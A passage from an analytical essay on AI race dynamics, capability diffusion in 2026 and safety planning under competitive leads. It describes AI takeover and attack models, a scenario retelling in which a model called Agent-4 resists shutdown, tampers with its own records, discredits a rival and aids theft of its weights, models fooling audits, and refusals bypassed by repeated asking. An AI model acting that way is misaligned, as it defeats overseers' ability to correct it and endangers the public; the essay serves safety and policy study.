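where R is the ratio of the two budgets and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With a ninefold yearly improvement, the lag would be one year. Faster improvement in efficiency thus shortens leads, while a widening gap between budgets lengthens them. The formula assumes that everyone gets each efficiency gain at once, and a leader that keeps its methods secret will be further ahead than the formula suggests.

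Published methods shrink a lead. A paper describing a training technique saves followers from repeating failed experiments, and even a bare announcement that something works helps them decide where to look. Publication helps less when followers can't afford the computers they need.

Followers can also *imitate outputs* by sending many questions to a stronger model, collecting the answers and training their own model on them. This can transfer useful behaviour at much less than the original cost, but only if the leader lets outsiders use the model. If the makers of a dangerous AGI run it only internally, outsiders have no answers to copy. Imitation therefore spreads valuable AI more than it spreads the most dangerous systems, unless the developer sells those too.

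Staff who change employers take their knowledge of which methods work with them. They usually can't take the trained parameters, so the new employer still has to pay for training. A thief who copies the parameters avoids that cost and gets the leader's current capability immediately, provided he has enough hardware to run the system. But he doesn't necessarily get the team that could build the next version, so a theft might erase a two-year lead, which could start growing again the following week. If the stolen system can do AI research, the thief may keep up for longer.

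These channels can affect H and W differently. Theft of dangerous AGI shortens W but could leave a negative H almost unchanged. When many actors can cheaply imitate last year's commercial models, they get valuable AI sooner, which lengthens H. Published research can also give them valuable AI sooner, but it may help the front-runner build dangerous AGI sooner too.

### Who can afford to compete

Leads also depend on how many teams enter the race. Economists use *all-pay contests* to model races in which every entrant pays and only the winner collects. Suppose two teams compete for dominant AGI, a prize worth 1. If team i invests x_i and its rival invests x_j, team i wins with probability

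p_i = a_i x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j).

Here a_i is the best chance that the team's technology allows, and b_i is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs c_i. Suppose that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will accept any outlay that doesn't lose money on average. It breaks even when the two teams' total investment reaches

ρ_i = a_i/c_i − b_i.

The team with the higher ρ can push total investment past the point where its rival breaks even, so the rival does best to invest nothing. For example, if c is 0.1 and b is 2 for both teams, and a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker, their break-even totals are 6 and 4. The stronger team invests 6 and has a 60% chance of building dominant AGI. Each unit the weaker team invested would cost 0.1 and return less than 0.075. With more than two teams, only those tied for the highest ρ invest.

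The prediction of a one-team race depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team wants profit rather than the best chance of winning, it would invest only 2 on its own, which leaves room for the weaker team. In the new equilibrium, the stronger team invests 1.5 and has a 20% chance of success, while the weaker team, still trying to maximise its chance of winning, invests 2.5 and has a 25% chance. A leader that invests cautiously can therefore attract a determined follower that is more likely to win than it is.

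The model can also include an *intermediate prize*, a result that has some value but less than dominant AGI. A team that misses the main prize may still win this one, and both teams can win it. If the intermediate prize is worth α and team i's best chance of getting it is d_i, then a_i + αd_i replaces a_i in the break-even formula. For example, a team with only a 15% best chance of dominant AGI, and the same costs and difficulty as before, has a break-even total of −0.5, so it doesn't invest. Adding an intermediate prize worth 0.5, with a best chance of 30%, raises that total to 1. The team then invests and has a 5% chance of building dominant AGI.

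Valuable AI is an intermediate prize in this sense because revenue from coding assistants or drug design pays for research that a distant and uncertain AGI might not justify. Its effect on H is ambiguous because the revenue encourages developers to build and sell valuable AI, which helps it spread, but also brings dangerous AGI closer. A government that promised to buy safe, limited systems would face the same problem unless it attached conditions to the money. Taxing the profits from dominant AGI would reduce the incentive to pursue it, though a company could move to a country without the tax.

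The model treats the race as one round of investment in which each team knows the other's strength. Real developers raise money again after each success, so an early sale can help a follower survive long enough to catch up, or help the leader outspend everyone in the next round.

### When a lead becomes dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought one project's chance of gaining it depended on how long the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, lasts compared with the gap between projects. AI Impacts summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). If rivals are typically a few months apart, a two-day takeoff will be over before the second project begins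 its own. In a thirty-year takeoff, many projects would be partway through at the same time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, reach a different-looking conclusion in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two AGIs that seek power. The first can attack the second, and the second can try to defend itself. Their model uses the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack (AT), the time needed to prepare a defence (DT) and the defender's lag (LT). Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is operating independently and able to attack or defend. Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT, and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI wins if

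AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out if it is the same for both systems. Takeoff speed, which was central for Bostrom, could still affect the outcome through AT, because a system that improves very quickly may also need less time to plan an attack. In the earlier table, a six-month lead leaves the front-runner 1.4 times as capable as the follower when p is 1 and 257 times as capable when p is 2. The front-runner in the second case could presumably attack much sooner.

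In one example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, with the numbers read as days, the follower is on average 15 days behind the first AGI, its defence takes 3 days and the leader's attack takes 30. The defence is ready 18 days after the first AGI becomes able to act and the attack comes on day 30, so the follower survives. Allowing for uncertainty, with a standard deviation of three days for the lag and the attack and one day for the defence, they put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3%. If the attack took 12 days on average and nothing else changed, the same 15-day lead would produce a single winner with a probability of about 92%.

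Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, at least at first. If an attacker and a defender have each found one flaw in a computer system, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker needs only one. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws would be in a much better position. More rivals also make dominance harder, because the first AGI has to beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready. The first AGI may also hold back if it isn't sure it is first, or if a failed attack would bring severe retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several AGIs, partly because some would probably be aligned with human interests even if most were not. That argument is much weaker if all the systems share the same flaw.

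In the simple model, the defender also starts preparing only once a second AGI is ready, but holders of valuable AI could begin much earlier. Suppose they need 400 days to repair their systems with this weaker AI, and the first dangerous AGI could attack 30 days after it appears. They finish in time only if H is more than 370 days. If H is two years, they have almost a year to spare. If it is six months, the attack comes about six months before they finish. A longer H protects them only if repairs made with valuable AI can withstand dangerous AGI.

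## How concentrated advanced AI is in 2026

Nobody can measure H or W before the first dangerous AGI arrives, and there is no public evidence that any team has built one. But researchers can measure how long today's capabilities take to spread from the first developer to others. If dangerous AGI spreads at a similar pace, those delays are a rough forecast of W. Researchers can also set a lower limit on H. For example, if fifty actors got valuable AI two years ago and nobody has dangerous AGI today, H is at least two years.

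### The leading companies

The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into one score for each model. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

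Few AI models stay in first place for long. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 further leaders up to June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch AI counts a new leader after any improvement, even one smaller than the margin of error, so some of these periods should probably be longer.

Seven weeks is also a poor estimate of the front-runner's lead, because companies often overtake their own models. In Epoch's scores up to August 2026, first place passed from one company to another only nine times, always among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI held it for seven months of 2025 with four models in a row. A lead should be measured by how long another company took to catch up. Google DeepMind took 103 days to beat the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic took 47 days to beat that of GPT-5.5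 Pro.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Which company is ahead depends on the test. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, while Astra led 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in an independent comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026).

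Other developers were further back. In early August, when the best score was 162, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba had reached 157 and 156, and Google DeepMind was at 155. Moonshot's five-point gap amounts to a little over four months.

The table counts the developers that had released a model with an Epoch score of at least 150, GPT-5's score, to show how that level of capability spread.

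| Developers at GPT-5's level | Date | Time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 7, 2025 | – |
| 2 | November 18, 2025 | 3.4 months |
| 5 | April 7, 2026 | 8 months |
| 10 | July 31, 2026 | just under 12 months |

The dates are approximate, since Epoch revises its estimates and one of the ten developers passed the threshold by less than 0.2 points. Six of the ten are American and four are Chinese, so only two countries have developers at this level. Mistral, the French developer, had reached only 142.5. Epoch AI finds that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

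### Open-weight models

Once an open-weight model has a capability, more actors can have it than the number of developers suggests. Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day as the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

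That figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

An average also hides large jumps in the lag. In mid-April, no open-weight model quite matched GPT-5, then more than eight months old. On April 20, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored above both GPT-5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro. Under the stricter rule, that release immediately cut the lag to five months.

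The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be seven or eight. Part of the difference between public and private results may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form.

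*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar result using a different index, from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in AISI's own cyberattack tests. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. The upper figure comes from simulated corporate networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates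 would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a closed model from November 2025.

AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The networks also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-run bank. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are.

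It's unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew from three months before October 2025 to four in 2026, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank from the range of six to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer cyber result that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

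### Unreleased and restricted models

All these lags run from one release to another, but a company has a model before it releases it. The lag in possession is

lag in releases + c − o,

where c is how long the closed developer holds its model back and o is how long the open-weight developer does. Suppose the releases are four months apart, the closed developer had been using its model for three months, and the open-weight developer published after one. The real lag is then six months.

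Outsiders rarely know c. Epoch gives unreleased models as a second reason its estimate may be too low. In a forecast of OpenAI's releases, FutureSearch describes rival companies as openly holding back stronger research models, but the forecast relies partly on rumours and doesn't measure the delay.

Some companies also release some models only to selected customers. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities then rose to more than 3.5 times their previous record. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the rise, since other tools were improving too. Still, a long W could give defenders this kind of head start, although only the selected partners could use Mythos directly.

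OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but reserved its strongest cyber functions for selected users. OpenAI tested Astra without the public version's safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, while OpenAI's previous best cyber model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a harder test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. Ordinary customers get a version that will not produce such attacks on request, so giving a single release date for Astra's capabilities would be misleading.

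A criminal without special access may get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's account of a joint British and American evaluation. For such a criminal, the practical lag is therefore the time until a good enough model appears without effective safeguards.

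Defenders can also benefit from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

### Computing power

Control of hardware is more concentrated than one would guess from the models' scores. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the United States has around ten times as much computing power as China. The article attributes this advantage to export controls and Nvidia's superior chips, and says it translates into a lead of about seven months.

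A seven-month lag is surprisingly short for a tenfold advantage. By the earlier formula for budgets and efficiency, that advantage gives a lag of about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year. For the lag to be only seven months, efficiency would have to improve more than fiftyfold each year.

The formula probably fails here for several reasons. American companies don't use all their extra computing power to train one model, since they also serve customers and run experiments. Followers can imitate a stronger model's outputs and read published research. Benchmarks may also overstate the followers' abilities. The mismatch appears between individual models as well as in national totals. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150.

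So far, concentrated computing power has not produced a long lead in released models, but it could matter more for dangerous AGI. A government that stole such a system but had a tenth of the owner's hardware could run only about a tenth as many copies to attack, defend or do research. Computing power is also scarce. Epoch AI finds that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than capacity, even though the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. In a shortage, those companies have considerable influence over who can use the strongest systems at scale.

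### Who has valuable AI

Below the frontier, capable AI has become cheap. One long attempt at an AISI network attack test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

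Affordable AI tools don't reach all income groups equally. In an April 2026 survey by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 37% of Meta AI's. The survey also found that Claude's use grew by over 40% between March and April but remained far below ChatGPT's. A household subscription is weak evidence that somebody holds *valuable* AI in the sense that matters for H, because everyday uses such as drafting letters don't make a power grid safer.

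Evidence of large benefits is clearer in software. Epoch searched the record of work on OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool whose code is public, for days when contributors completed unusually large pieces of work. The share of such days rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch calls these signs of help from AI, but the contributors are not typical, since they work on an AI coding tool. A count of hospitals and grid operators that have used AI to repair their own systems would be much better evidence about H than subscriber numbers.

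### What a few months are worth

The significance of a six-month lag depends on how much capability changes in that time. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still holds, the eight-point gap of early 2026 means that closed models could do tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could, for example twelve hours of work instead of four.

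The difference can be even larger on a single skill. Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the rise had been steady, that lag would equal about 36 percentage points.

An average rate of progress is a poor basis for prediction if capability improves in jumps. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability since its testing began in 2023. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's July comparison all came out before those gains, so AISI warns that its result can't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly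 weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Other attacks don't require the newest capability. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can look for the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model could do even better, but that does little to protect users. Mozilla needs to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

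AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. This lag is closer to W than to H, because it starts when the first developer has the capability. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the defender. A browser company can get a fix to most of its users within weeks, but an electricity company that needs 400 days to fix its control systems will still be vulnerable when the capability becomes common.

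### How close 2026 is to the mixed case

If a model at GPT-5's level counts as valuable AI, H is already positive for m = 10, even counting only developers, unless some team built dangerous AGI in secret before July 31, 2026. H is positive for a much larger m if everyone who can run an open-weight model counts. If actors must also have used AI to strengthen their defences, the sign of H is much less certain.

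The situation in 2026 resembles the mixed case less closely on W, which lasts for years in that case. Two companies lead at any given moment, but many others reach each level quickly. Ten developers matched GPT-5 within a year, and Kimi K2.6, published eight and a half months after GPT-5, made that level available to anyone with suitable hardware. By the one-year cutoff used earlier, W would be short for fifty holders but long for fifty developers, since only ten had reached GPT-5's level after a year.

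On these numbers, 2026 is a mixed case that could easily become the distributed case with quick spread. W could be longer mainly because dangerous AGI might not spread the way GPT-5 did. Its owner could keep it internal, and a government might forbid anyone to publish an equivalent. Theft could undo both precautions, and the release data don't help estimate how likely theft is.

If AI were moving toward the concentrated situation, the gap *between companies* would grow. If one company set several records in a row while its nearest rival fell 14 points behind, its lead would be about a year, several times what the lead was in September 2026. Longer delays before release would be another sign, as would a decision by Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek to stop publishing the parameters of their best models. Outsiders would keep the AI they already had, so H would remain positive, but that AI might no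 longer be much use against what the leaders were building.

Open-weight models that match the restricted ones would be evidence of quick spread. Mythos Preview is a good test because it was such a large jump in capability and Anthropic initially gave it to so few users. If an open-weight model matched it on AISI's simulated networks by the end of 2026, the jump would have spread in about eight months. If none had matched it by the summer of 2027, the lag would exceed every cyber lag AISI has reported, and W for the most dangerous capabilities might be longer than the general index suggests.

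## Research needs when a few teams are ahead

A team with a two-year lead can stop for six months to examine its system and still be first. A team with a lead of a few weeks can do this only if its rivals stop too. In both cases only a few teams hold dangerous AGI, but the two cases call for different research. When one team is far ahead, the outcome depends almost entirely on what happens inside it, including whether its leaders use the time they have. In a close race, each team's choices also depend on what it believes about the others.

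### One leader or several

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, a company called OpenBrain dominates the American field. In one ending, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story, but two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists.

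The race is close, so a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris spends 7% and OpenBrain 3%. NeuroMorph then retrains the model but can't tell whether it has fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it. It puts the model to work on research anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead.

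Rivalry also provides an outside check. After a leak about Agent-4, the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's best model, to test each other. Within a week they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and drawn attention to suspicious episodes in Elara-3's records, so the human scientists can't be sure which model to believe. The president has Agent-4 shut down. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which escapes and later publishes its own parameters.

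The story doesn't isolate the effect of a close race, because its author not only made the rivals closer but also had Agent-4 fight back and made alignment slightly easier than in *AI 2027*. His more general point, which doesn't depend on the plot, is that more companies produce a wider variety of systems. This makes it more likely that somebody builds an aligned AGI and also that somebody builds a misaligned one. If each of three companies independently had a 30% chance of success, there would be a 66% chance of at least one aligned system and a 97% chance of at least one misaligned system. With a single company, the figures are 30% and 70%. The extra companies help only if an aligned system can restrain a misaligned one, and they help less if they all use the same flawed methods.

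### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how careful competing teams will be when care slows them down. Each of n teams has a capability x between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest x − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

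A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called *enmity*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, but capabilities often differ by several points. If μ is 0.5, an unskilled team that takes no precautions can beat a skilled and careful one.

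The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that *nobody knows any team's capability*, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e × s, so the expected gain is ε × e × s/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and would now run a higher risk of disaster. Gain and cost balance at

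s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If *each team knows only its own capability*, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the worst risks come when even the best team is weak. With k standing for en − e + 1, the overall probability of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

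If *every capability is public*, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must go just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. Over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and otherwise

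1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes this race much more dangerous, and halving the enmity between teams makes it safer. In the model, adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

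Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when it knows everyone's, the reverse of the order in the table.

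The size of the leader's lead can determine whether public knowledge of capabilities raises or lowers the risk of disaster. In a race between two teams with e at 1, μ at 2 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 if each team knows only its own capability, which leaves a 25% risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. But if the follower's capability is 0.4 and both capabilities are public, the leader chooses complete safety because it knows the follower is too far behind to threaten it.

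### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. They model two states, and if the states' scores differ by d, the one ahead wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a gap of 0.3, the leading state wins 65% of the time if m is 2 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

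High decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, since dropping a precaution is more tempting when it almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity was high, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found this only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. A state that knows it is far behind gives up, and two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

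They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A follower may test dangerous systems too, and if its tests add to the danger, each state gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own caution, so both are less cautious. This fits AI development better than the original assumption, because a laboratory in third place still trains and runs its models.

They use the atomic bomb as a historical example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government soon put enormous resources into moving quickly. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the researchers picked cases that fit.

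Nobody has a good estimate of m for AI. The leader on Epoch AI's index changes often, which suggests that a small lead doesn't guarantee the next one. But if AI begins to speed up AI research a lot, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive. An estimate of m, and some warning when it is rising, would help a government decide whether companies should have to publish what their best systems can do or report it confidentially.

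In both models, a team also has to give up speed to gain safety. But a company whose AI system ruins customers' data may lose more time than it saved by skipping safety work, and some safety work makes a product better. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends steering research toward technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. In a close race, this may be the most valuable alignment research, because teams don't need an agreement with their rivals to adopt a safety method that doesn't slow them down.

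### Aligning the system that exists

The leading team has to decide whether a particular model does what its developers intend. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a cycle for this. Auditors examine the model during training with several methods in parallel, including inspecting its internal workings. If they see signs of misalignment, the developers roughly identify the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. If the developers keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

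Retraining a model until it passes its audits carries a risk. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, 47% of the models that pass are misaligned. Repeated failures suggest that the misalignment rate is high, so a company whose model passes on the tenth attempt should trust the result less than one whose model passes on the first. These figures may also be too low, because retraining could teach a model to fool the audits it failed.

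Researchers could measure how often audits detect hidden bad goals by building models with such goals and giving them to auditors who aren't told which models have them. A company's leaders would need that detection rate before a launch, as would any outside evaluator whose approval they wanted. A team two years ahead can use an audit that takes six months, but hardly any team will run it when the gap between competitors is one month.

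*Ten people on the inside* recommends research on safety techniques that a company could use on a small budget. It also suggests that a responsible company trailing an irresponsible leader should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from its own models.

### How to spend a lead

Plans for using a lead differ in how much time they assume and who has to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, announced in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is one of its six authors. *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a summary by the company TIMEWELL, lists the alternatives that the scenario sketches. The table adds who would have to cooperate and roughly how much time each plan provides.

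| Plan | What happens | Who must be willing | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Development stops indefinitely | The governments of every country able to continue | No fixed limit |
| A | The US and China slow down together | Both governments | About a decade |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI development | The American government | The existing lead plus whatever sabotage adds |
| C | The leader spends part of its lead on safety | One company's leaders | A few months |
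| D | The leader races at full speed | Only the staff who work on safety | Little or none |

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted a technical plan for C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a responsible company has a lead of one to 12 months. Under their plan, the company should keep improving its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people, and then pause, because stopping at that point gives it the most useful assistants for its safety work. During the pause, it tries to make those assistants trustworthy enough to take over the research. It should save part of its lead for after the handover, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors safely.

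When a leading company should pause depends on circumstances such as the size of its lead and the quality of its security. A company with an unusually long lead can stop earlier, while its systems are still easy to control. If a leader has poor security, its rival may advance mainly by stealing from it. The leader then loses almost none of its lead by slowing down, because the rival slows down too.

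Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap a very rough draft, and they don't claim it makes the world safe. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely result. They also expect real companies to do worse by improving their systems too quickly and never deliberately deciding when people should hand over to AI.

The time a plan provides also determines which research is worth starting. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that powerful AI could help scientists emulate a human brain on a computer within three to five years, which would give people minds as fast as the systems they supervise. The project fits within Plan A's decade, but they call it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

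A lead of a few months may be too short to finish the necessary safety work. In an invented example, launching a new system without safety work carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and each month of work lowers that risk by four percentage points, to 6% after six months. The leader is four months ahead of a follower that would launch as soon as it could, without safety work. If the leader takes all six months, the follower launches first and the world faces the 30% risk. If the leader launches just before the follower can, the risk is 14%. With a lead of only one month, it would be 26%.

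The leader might make up the missing two months in several ways. It could do part of the work in advance on weaker models, or use its own AI to speed the work up. If two of the six months are for judgements that only people can make, and AI does the rest three times as fast, the work takes three months and ten days. That fits within four months, but not if the leader wants to keep one month in reserve for after the handover. The leader could also share its results with the follower. The follower's launch at the end of month four would then carry a risk of about 14% instead of 30%, and the leader would have less reason to hurry.

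Every number in the example is a guess, and real companies have few better estimates. Rehearsing safety work on current models could show how long each task takes and which tasks AI speeds up. The people deciding when to pause would then have a schedule to compare with their lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* attempts similar planning for an imaginary developer called Magma, with rules of thumb for dividing limited resources between safety goals over time.

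### Keeping the system from thieves

A thief who copies the trained parameters can end a four-month lead, and the safety work planned for it, in an afternoon. In the *AI 2027* variant, the system itself helps the thieves, so guards who watch only people and outside networks would miss the system's role in the theft.

One defence is to make models slow to copy. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a companion essay to *AI 2040* by a blogger who helped write that work, describes data centres whose outgoing connections are so narrow that copying a model over the network would take decades. At 100 kilobits a second, a ten-terabyte model would take about 25 years to send. Guards would also search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices.

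But a connection limited to 100 kilobits a second carries only about 2,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers and far too little for millions of customers. A company in a close race needs revenue from those customers, so it has to allow a faster connection and check ordinary answers for stolen parameters hidden among them. A company that is years ahead could keep its best system behind the slow connection.

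When a few teams are ahead, useful research would end in a test that a company could fail. For instance, a team with an intelligence agency's budget, inside help and a cooperating AI could spend six months trying to steal the company's model. If the team succeeded, the company's security staff would learn which route worked. A government could require that such an attempt fail before it allows the next training run.

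### Who gives the orders

Securing an AI system against outsiders does not protect against its owners, who may be the danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks who could refuse to cooperate, and replacing them with AI systems may remove that check.

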